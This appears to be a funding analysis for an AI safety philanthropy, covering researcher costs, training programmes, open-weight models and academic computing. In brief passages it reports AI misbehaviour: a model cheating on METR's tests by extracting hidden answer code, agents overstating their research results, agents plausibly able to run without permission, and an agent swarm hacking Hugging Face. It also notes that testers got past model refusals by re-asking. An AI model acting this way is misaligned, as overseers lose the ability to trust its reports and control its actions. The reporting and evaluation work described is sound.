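Useful results can also be cheap. The EvalEval Coalition designed a common format for AI test results so that researchers can compare scores from different laboratories. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has adopted the format. Founders Pledge gave the coalition $63,000 to build a public dashboard based on it.

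Safety research often has only a weak link to the developers who could use it. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship pays outside researchers for six months and gives them access to OpenAI's models. Waters (2026) notes in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* that such fellows typically have no authority over product releases, and that OpenAI gave no details of how their findings would affect its decisions. A foundation that wants developers to adopt the research it funds should ask applicants which team at which company would use the result, and whether anyone there has agreed to look at it.

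### The cost of a researcher-year

There is no standard price for a year of one safety researcher's work, but the largest grant in the field allows an estimate. Coefficient Giving is giving $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. In its launch announcement, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

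If the team grows steadily from 10 people to 60 over two years and then stays at 60, the cost of employing one person for a year depends on how long the money lasts.

| If the grant lasts | Staff-years | Cost per staff-year, base only | Cost per staff-year, whole grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 70 | $1.5 million | $2.3 million |
| Three years | 130 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million |

These figures cover support staff, computing and a small budget for grants to other researchers as well as salaries. They are high for the field because Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits usually offer, though it does not try to match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. At the lower end of the range, a fellow in the autumn 2026 round of MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, receives $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Over a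 full year that would come to $156,000, before housing, travel and supervision.

At $1 million per staff-year, $1 billion would employ 1,000 people for a year. That is more than twice the number who took part in MATS in its first four years, so a large foundation may run short of researchers before it runs short of money.

Hiring by one grantee can also leave fewer researchers for others. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, an existing safety nonprofit. The grant therefore adds less than the work of 40 to 80 researchers, because several of them were already doing safety research with other funding. Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers who could start new groups, and it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring.

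### Training more researchers

MATS is one of the main programmes for training new safety researchers. It pairs fellows with mentors from AI companies, universities and nonprofits for 10 to 12 weeks. By early 2026, 446 fellows had taken part and co-authored more than 150 papers. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work directly on AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and Timaeus.

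These results reflect careful selection as well as training. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 received offers. Many of those 120 could have found a job in the field without MATS.

A 2025 survey of 123 alumni has the same weakness, and successful and engaged alumni were also more likely to answer it. MATS describes the results as an upper bound on its impact. Among the 20 respondents from one 2024–25 cohort, 75% had published since the programme and 30% had received funding. Among the 18 from the newest cohort, who had had less time to publish, 33% had published and 22% had received funding. Some of the employment categories are hard to interpret, because the same table puts 94% of the newest cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents named better research skills, 30 a stronger CV and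 24 professional contacts. A stronger CV helps a fellow compete for a job but does not by itself increase the amount of safety research.

Mentors already rank the applicants to their projects, so MATS could settle much of this by comparing the later careers of fellows just above the cut-off with those of applicants just below it.

Until someone does this, a foundation can estimate how much the answer matters. Stipend and computing for a 10-week autumn fellow cost about $30,000. If one fellow in four would otherwise have left the field, each additional researcher costs $120,000. If only one in ten would have left, each costs $300,000. Housing, mentors and staff add to both figures, but even the higher one is well below the cost of a staff-year at Resolution. Training therefore looks like good value, as long as there are enough mentors and jobs for the fellows. Most of the mentors are working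 safety researchers, so a much larger programme would take time away from research.

### What the companies will not pay for

AI companies employ many safety researchers and would do some of the work a foundation might fund even without its money. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced the $7.5 million it gave the Alignment Project, OpenAI says that work that depends on building and releasing models belongs inside the companies, and that exploratory research that tests different assumptions often suits outsiders better.

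This division follows the companies' incentives. A company gains directly from a method that stops its model deceiving customers, and it has the model, data and engineers to develop one. It gains much less from basic research that also benefits all its competitors or takes ten years to become useful. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* therefore treats such research as a public good that needs philanthropic money. Resolution argues that the companies' safety teams have settled on too few approaches, most of them experimental and few theoretical. It also wants to be free to raise the alarm if it finds only obstacles.

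The companies give some money to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, their joint safety body, announced just over $5 million for 11 projects. Thinking Machines offers up to $50,000 of credits on its own platform to people who study the safety of open-weight models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The $5 million and OpenAI's $7.5 million together are less than 1% of the philanthropic total expected for 2026.

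Independent testing is the clearest case of work that AI companies will not fully pay for, because a tester who depends on the developer's money has a reason to soften the findings. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, relies on donors. In the first half of 2026 it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and confidential information about how the companies use them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without permission, but could not have hidden a sizeable operation from an active investigation. One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents. No single company could have produced this assessment, because its competitors would not have shown it their internal models.

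The companies still control access to unreleased models. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text METR published (METR 2026). A foundation can fund testers so that they don't need the company's money, but seeing an unreleased model still requires the company's consent or a law.

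Outside groups are also useful when something goes wrong, but a funder cannot create one in the week after an incident. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Redwood existed and had the right staff because Coefficient Giving had helped start it and kept funding it, including with a $36 million grant (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

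A foundation should not assume that every underfunded group is neglected. The staff post on grantmakers gives several reasons why a good organisation may have a funding gap. It may be trying to attract a second funder, Coefficient Giving may have judged its next project to be below the bar, or it may be waiting because grantmakers are short of time. A new foundation adds most when an organisation is waiting and least when its project was judged below the bar, and the foundation can find out which reason applies by asking.

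### Results that do not last

Safety research loses value when AI models change, because a method that works on one model may fail on its successor and a test may stop measuring what it used to. Schmidt Sciences describes many current tests as brittle and easy for developers to train against, and warns that fixes do not carry over reliably from one family of models to another.

A foundation that pays for a test should expect to pay for its maintenance too. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its set of software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model exploited faults in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The tasks had given useful results for earlier models, but METR now needs new ones.

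Evidence from inside Anthropic is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has stopped trying to explain them completely and now prioritises safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Lindsey also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, so attempts to shape a model's character may change its behaviour only in narrow situations. Kutasov and colleagues had reported more hopeful findings in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). Training older Claude models on cases that resembled a particular test improved their performance on that test but not on separate audits. However, training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas almost to zero.

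The two accounts are compatible because some methods carry over to new situations and many do not. A good score on the test a method was designed for does not show whether it will carry over. A foundation can get that evidence by funding a second team to try a promising method on a model its inventors never used. Companies have little reason to check each other's methods, so most of these tests would probably not happen without the grant. They would also cost much less than inventing a new method.

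Research that is useful only briefly can still be worth funding. A monitoring tool that works for 18 months is valuable if the most dangerous models arrive during those months. A funder who expects powerful AI within three years should spend more on such work, and less on basic theory, than one who expects it in twenty. Coefficient Giving has a team that plans for powerful AI arriving soon, while its other AI teams hedge across several timelines.

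### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety research also speeds up AI development. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Irving played an important early role in developing it at OpenAI and DeepMind. It remains the main technique for getting models to behave as people want, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell to hundreds of millions of people, which brought in money to build more powerful models.

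The same problem arises in cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws can help the software's owner repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Thinking Machines suggests that some skills, such as detecting attacks and strengthening systems, may help defenders more, while exploiting flaws and avoiding detection favour attackers. This is a hypothesis for its grantees to test, so a foundation cannot yet rely on it when choosing projects.

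People can also move from safety research to AI development. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, published in 2024, lists only three alumni who reported working on AI capabilities. Two of them were on teams that train Anthropic's models, and one of those two also worked on alignment. Open Philanthropy's early grant to OpenAI raises a similar worry on a larger scale. One reader of the post on grantmakers called it "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

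The usual defence of such grants is that the companies would soon have discovered the same techniques themselves, so a grant hardly speeds them up. This may often be true, but it also weakens the case for the grant. If a company would have found a training method six months later, the foundation has brought forward both the faster development and the extra safety by only six months. The grant's value then depends on whether safety gains more from those months than capability does.

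The risk that safety research will also make models more capable varies by type of work. Outside tests of dangerous abilities probably do little to improve models, although developers may train on a test once it is public. New training methods carry the largest risk, because anything that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. For research that lies in between, Resolution publishes openly by default after checking whether others could misuse the results. A foundation could require a similar check in its grant agreements.

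### Spending on people or on computing

AI agents now write code and run experiments, so a safety group can get some of its work done by buying computing power instead of hiring. Budgets are shifting toward computing. MATS gave its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. In the autumn round, it cut the weekly stipend slightly and raised weekly computing from $1,000 to about $1,850, which increased computing's share of the combined total from 44% to 62%. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan for larger computing budgets, though it also encourages higher salaries. The change is still modest at Epoch AI, whose *Funders* shows a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million for general support in October.

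How far this can go depends on what agents can do without people. METR found that agents can complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to check, but do much worse at strategic judgement. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar limit. Researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

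*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt used thousands of dollars of computing and achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents also overstated their results, so someone had to check them. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, and neither fully solved the task.

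These findings come from a handful of research questions, and agents are improving quickly. For now, the findings suggest that more computing makes researchers more productive but does not replace them. The scarce skills become choosing the question and recognising when an agent's answer is wrong. A foundation should therefore fund computing and experienced researchers together.

Resolution is betting that the balance will shift further. It chose to combine theory with experiments partly because mathematical proofs let people check an agent's work. It was also encouraged by an AI model's disproof in 2026 of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem. It concedes that agents still lack the judgement to choose which theorems are worth proving, and it is not confident that automation will work in time. If it does, Resolution is prepared to raise at least ten times its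 initial target of $100–150 million, mostly to pay for AI models to do research. Safety research could then absorb far more money than it can today, because a foundation can buy more computing within weeks but needs years to train more researchers.

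## Funding open models

Some safety research requires outsiders to examine the internals of a model, and the companies that build the strongest models do not allow this. A foundation can pay for models that anyone may download. But companies already give away dozens of trained models, so the value of a grant depends on what it adds to them.

### Levels of openness

Most people use the strongest models through a website or a programming interface (API), and the developer can change or withdraw a model at any time. Researchers with only this access can measure how a model behaves but cannot examine how it reaches an answer.

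| Level | What the developer releases | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Access through an API | Ask questions and measure the answers |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Trained parameters, with conditions on their use | Run the model privately, retrain it and study its internal activity, within the licence |
| Open weights, unrestricted | Trained parameters | The same for any purpose, including selling the result |
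| Fully open | Parameters, training data, code and intermediate versions | Repeat the training with one change, or trace a behaviour to the data behind it |

Open weights are enough for many uses. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and a laboratory can build on one without the risk that the developer will replace it during a study. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires the weights.

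Researchers who have only a model's weights cannot check what data it was trained on. If the model solves a hard problem, they cannot check whether the problem and its answer were in that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

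### Who pays now

Companies pay for most open-weight models, and many of the strongest come from China, including Moonshot's Kimi, Z.ai's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models. In the United States, OpenAI, Google and Amazon have released weights too.

Developers have commercial reasons to release open models. A free model attracts customers to the developer's paid hosting and takes business from rivals. This incentive has grown as the models have improved. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's famous R1 model of January 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

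A company that releases open models can stop doing so or keep some models closed. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark model of April 2026 as available only through an API. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models but keeps some of the larger ones, such as Qwen3-Max, closed.

Fully open models come mainly from nonprofits and public institutions. The best-known are the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). In 2025, the US National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million and Nvidia promised $77 million, for a total of $152 million. According to *Ai2 and fully Open AI models*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, an OLMo release includes the training data, code, recipes and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Ai2 has since switched on the Nvidia systems that the grant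 pays for, and it plans to publish each training run so that others can reuse and extend it.

Switzerland has paid for a similar model with public money. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, data and code.

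Current AI is the closest thing to a foundation for open AI. The French government, several foundations and some companies launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million, and it hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It supports public datasets and open tools as well as models, so a philanthropy should not count its whole budget as money for training models.

### What a training run costs

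Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The cost of renting the chips is:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed in use × 3,600) × price per hour

A training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 69 million chip-hours if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40% of that speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's estimates for three models. The GPT-5 figure is speculative because OpenAI has not published one.

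| Run | Operations | Chip-hours | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (open weights) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.0 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 46 million | $92 million | $183 million |
| Example run | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million | $278 million |

A speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second corresponds to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. The newer Blackwell chips are about 2.5 times as fast at the same kind of arithmetic, so the $2 column still applies if they rent for $5 an hour. The $4 column shows the cost when chips are scarce, or the cost at $2 an hour for a less experienced team that uses only 20% of the chips' speed.

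The formula gives realistic answers. DeepSeek's technical report on its December 2024 model, V3, put the final training run at 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments, which a new team would have to pay for.

These estimates assume that experiments use twice as much computing as the final run and that the project employs 100 people for a year at $500,000 each. A run of 5 × 10²⁴ operations, about the size used for recent open-weight models, would cost $7 million. Experiments would add $14 million and staff $50 million, for a total of $71 million, 70% of it for staff. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the total would be $467 million, with 11% for staff.

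The smaller project would take 7% of a $1 billion annual budget, and the larger one nearly half. But each would need 100 engineers, many of whom could otherwise do safety research.

### Computing power and better methods

Leading developers often need fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit covers all of training, including reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.

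The formula puts the computing cost of such a model's final run at less than $140 million. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, it spent $140 million about every 31 hours, though the total also includes serving customers.

The largest models probably cost more. Vladimir Nesov guesses that training Claude Fable 5.0 may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that Anthropic's next large model may need 1.5 × 10²⁷. At $2 an hour, those training runs would cost about $420 million and $2.1 billion. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that a foundation could not keep up with the largest models for long.

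Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in models' ability to better algorithms. In an example from his article, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 scored almost the same after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They then reached 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability because the company improved the reinforcement learning that followed.

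Companies keep many of these methods secret, so a nonprofit with the same chips would probably train a weaker model unless it hired people who knew the methods or rediscovered them through its own experiments.

A later developer can match an earlier model cheaply. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, using an estimated eleven times as much computing. Part of the saving may come from distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. A foundation willing to stay behind the leading developer can get a capable model for a small fraction of the leader's budget.

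### How far open models trail

The best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one at the start of December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index.

| Model, 3 December 2026 | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed leader) | 368 | 0 |
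| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (best US open-weight model) | 323 | 177 |

The gap between open and closed models changes quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind simply because time passed before the next open release. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

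Other measurements mostly give larger gaps between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026. In a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind. Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. The gap would narrow if that continued. Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can train on similar questions.

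Users who need the best available model will pay for a closed one, while those who need only what the best models could do last spring can download an open model, which is often cheaper to run. A foundation therefore has little reason to spend $467 million on another general-purpose model that would be a few months behind the best ones at release and fall further behind every week.

The gap for fully open models matters less, because researchers use them for a different purpose.

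### Research that needs the training data

Razeghi and colleagues tested language models on arithmetic and counted how often each number appeared in the training text (*Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, 2022). The models, which the nonprofit research group EleutherAI had trained on a public dataset, were much more accurate with common numbers than with rare ones, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points. A model that had simply learned arithmetic would not show such a difference. Nobody outside the developer could have done this study on a closed model, because the counts require the training data.

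Checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training, also let researchers study how the amount of training affects a model. Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took checkpoints of a small OLMo model and taught each one to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens (pieces of text) did over 2% worse on several standard tests than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, although developers had generally assumed that more training text would help. The researchers could not have made this comparison with only the finished model.

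Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's answer word for word. This helps a user judge whether the model copied a claim or put it together itself.

These studies used models far weaker than the leading ones of their time. That limits what they can show about abilities that only strong models have, such as sabotaging a long project without being caught. It matters less for basic questions about how training shapes behaviour.

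### The risks of release

Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone may have a copy, and the developer cannot recall the model, monitor its use, ban users or repair weak safeguards. The second International AI Safety Report, an independent expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, made the same case in February 2026. It also said that open weights benefit research and business, especially for groups with few resources.

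Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often undo this with a little more training. Retraining is not always necessary. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattack tasks, the model occasionally refused, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Open models now have serious cyberattack abilities. One UK AISI test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, got about as far as the closed Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. A full attempt cost about $46 in computing with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. A month later, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

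These simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results overstate what a model could do to a well-protected company. A test by Epoch AI in October 2026 was closer to real conditions. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update. GLM 5.3 used such fixes to work out the underlying flaws and wrote working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

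The gap between open and closed models gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. UK AISI measured this gap at 4 to 7 months for recent models, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3. A grant that brought the best open model closer to the frontier would also shorten the time defenders have.

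Publishing the training recipe carries a separate risk. Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on monitoring large computing clusters, on the assumption that dangerous models need them. backslashN argues that Kaplan's figures undermine that assumption, because good methods let a developer do more with less computing. If a fully open project published a major gain in efficiency, it would help everyone who trains models, including groups that nobody monitors.

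### Replies to the case against release

Supporters of open release reply that people defending against cyberattacks need these models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot.

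Papadatos's point is strong for organisations that are slow to update their software, including most hospitals and local governments. The Firefox result supports it, since the attacks worked after a fix was published but before it reached users' machines.

A better reply for a foundation is that its model may add no risk, because an attacker will use the strongest free model. If Kimi K3.1 Pro is already online, a weaker model with published data gives the attacker nothing new. This argument fails if the funded model is the best free one at something dangerous, even if it is mediocre overall. A model trained on a large collection of biology papers could reach that point and still be poor at writing code.

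Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers at EleutherAI, UK AISI and other institutions removed text related to biological weapons from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on text about biological threats, using up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models remained resistant, whereas earlier safeguards, added after training, usually fail within a few dozen steps.

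A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. The models in the experiment were small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from what remains. Cyberattacks are probably harder to filter than biology, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, and a model without it would be worse at programming.

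Filtering also complicates full openness, because publishing the removed documents would give attackers a ready-made collection for retraining the model. A filtered model can still be almost fully open if only approved researchers can access the removed text.

### What a foundation adds

A foundation adds the least when it funds models that release only their weights. Companies spend far more on such models, and their best free ones will usually be stronger. But companies have little reason to publish training data, which competitors could copy and copyright holders could use in court.

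Training a model repeatedly with one deliberate change is an even clearer gap. A company that trains a model to sell it has little use for ten slightly different copies, but a researcher who wants to know whether a certain kind of text makes a model deceptive needs them. EleutherAI's Pythia project set a precedent in 2023 with 16 models in eight sizes, all trained on text in the same order, with 154 checkpoints each. A run of 10²⁴ operations costs about $1.4 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so ten variants would cost $14 million in computing. Adding 40 staff at $500,000 each would bring the project to $34 million for a year, excluding experiments, or about a fifth of Ai2's whole grant.

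Such a project would complement Ai2, which already has money for general scientific models. A second organisation doing the same work would compete for the same engineers and add less. A foundation could instead pay Ai2 to train variants for safety researchers, or pay safety researchers to use the checkpoints Ai2 has already published. University researchers will also need chips to work with the models, though far fewer than training requires.

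A foundation can also pay to keep a model in use after its developer has moved on. Mozilla's examples of open AI include a phone app that works without a signal and diagnoses cassava disease for East African farmers. Updating a small model like this takes years and brings in little revenue, as does documenting a research model and fixing its bugs.

Before any release, the grant should pay an independent tester to compare the model's biological and cyber abilities with those of the best open model. Testing would cost little compared with training, since UK AISI's network attack test cost less than $100 a run. If the new model is clearly better at something dangerous, the developer should give the weights only to vetted researchers until other developers' open models have caught up.

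## Computing power for academic researchers

A university can download a strong open model for free, but its researchers need processors to run it, retrain it or study its internal activity. Most AI work uses graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Companies have far more of them than universities do.

### How far universities trail companies

Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, named this gap the "compute divide". They analysed 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the 50 top-ranked universities had played a growing part since 2012, when deep learning took off. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, examined 650 notable models and found that academic laboratories built about 65% of the most computing-intensive ones in the early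 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s.

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The sample was small and recruited through word of mouth, social media and chat groups. But in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) also found a median of four GPUs in papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024. Papers understate the true number somewhat. In the 140 cases they could check, 46% of first authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported.

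Researchers have more computing power than they did in 2020, but the computing used in the largest training runs has grown much faster. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied papers from three leading language-technology conferences. Among those that gave enough detail, the median paper's hardware became 14 times as powerful between 2020 and 2025. The 2025 median equals only four A100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models has doubled about every five months, a rate that amounts to about 4,000-fold growth in five years. Companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI found none from a university.

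Academics can do more with four A100 GPUs than many of them assume. Khandelwal and colleagues timed short runs and estimated that they could train a one-billion-parameter Pythia model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, compared with 192 GPU-days for the original run. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would take 170 days. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment needed several models of that size, so a typical academic could not have run it.

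### Four ways to provide computing power

A foundation can give researchers credits for a commercial cloud, build or join a shared cluster, support a national programme, or arrange access to companies' models.

| Way | Who allocates it | Cost | How it ages | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits | The cloud company, or a university or foundation that holds the credits | About $2 to $4 per GPU-hour | Users can switch to newer chips, but credits can expire | Someone in each research group who can set up cloud machines |
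| Shared cluster | The member institutions | Tens of millions of dollars, then electricity and staff | Newer chips overtake it in two or three years, but it remains usable for longer | A permanent team to run it and help users |
| National programme | A government agency, after expert review | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a large new machine | As for a shared cluster, unless the government keeps adding machines | Operators, reviewers and trainers |
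| Access to companies' models | The company | Free or discounted accounts, or credits for each use | The company updates the models and can withdraw old ones | No operators, but the university may have to approve the use |

Awarding academics access to companies' models does not guarantee that anyone uses it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offer academics AI models or computing, most of them run by AI companies. Six did not state how long access lasts, and seven reported no measure of use or results. Universities can also delay use. Lavinda received a workspace for 25 people, but the university required a review of even free AI tools, and 18 days after requesting one, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. This is a single case, but a foundation could find out how common such delays are by asking each grantee for the date of first use.

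### NAIRR, Empire AI and Isambard-AI

Three public programmes show how far different budgets go.

| | NAIRR pilot (US) | Empire AI Beta (New York) | Isambard-AI (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2024 | August 2026 | July 2025 |
| Money | $35 million over five years, for coordination only | $40 million | £225 million (about $300 million) |
| Newest chips | 1,360 H100-class GPUs | 288 Blackwell GPUs | 5,448 H100-class GPUs |
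| Users | About 900 teams and educators in 2.5 years | Ten member institutions | About 1,000 projects in the first year |
| Demand | Over 600 requests and 350 approved projects by April 2025 | Over 300 projects queued at launch | Every call oversubscribed |

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers time on computers that federal agencies already fund, and passes on services that companies and nonprofits donate. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application process. Applicants send up to three pages, at least two reviewers read them, and a committee matches the selected projects to machines. Applicants get an answer within three months, and those selected must use the award within a year.

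Approval figures in Antypas (2025), *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*, imply that NAIRR met a little under 60% of requests, though some may still have been under review. The amount of computing was small by industry standards. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated early in the pilot that the total on offer was about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training the open-weight model GLM-4.7 took more than that.

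*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the $35 million will pay for a central office in San Diego with a web portal, training and user support. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) rules out spending the money on the main computers, so NAIRR depends on machines and gifts that it does not control. In January 2026, its list of donated services marked Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's DGX Cloud as "on pause". Federal money is also uncertain, because a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion for NSF, 20% less than the year before (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026).

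Beta, the second machine that New York's universities share through Empire AI, is part of a state initiative that now totals $500 million, according to UBNow (2026), the University at Buffalo's news site. It has about one chip for each waiting project, based on Empire AI's chip count and the number of projects reported by the State University of New York (SUNY). The system cost about $139,000 per GPU, including storage and 60 nodes of ordinary processors. The Flatiron Institute, part of the Simons Foundation, is a founding member, so a foundation can join a cluster as a user as well as a donor.

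Isambard-AI is the largest of the three. The University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that every call for applications was oversubscribed but gives no application counts, so the share of requests met is unknown. Running non-stop, the machine supplies about 48 million GPU-hours a year. Divided equally among 1,000 projects, that is five or six GPUs each, running all year. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists awards ranging from a maximum of 10,000 GPU-hours for beginners to 1.4 million for the largest projects, or about 3% of the yearly supply. Companies can apply too, which leaves less for universities.

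### Renting or buying 10,000 GPUs

Renting 10,000 GPUs for a year at $2 per GPU-hour costs about $175 million (10,000 × 8,760 hours × $2), which is more than a sixth of a $1 billion annual budget.

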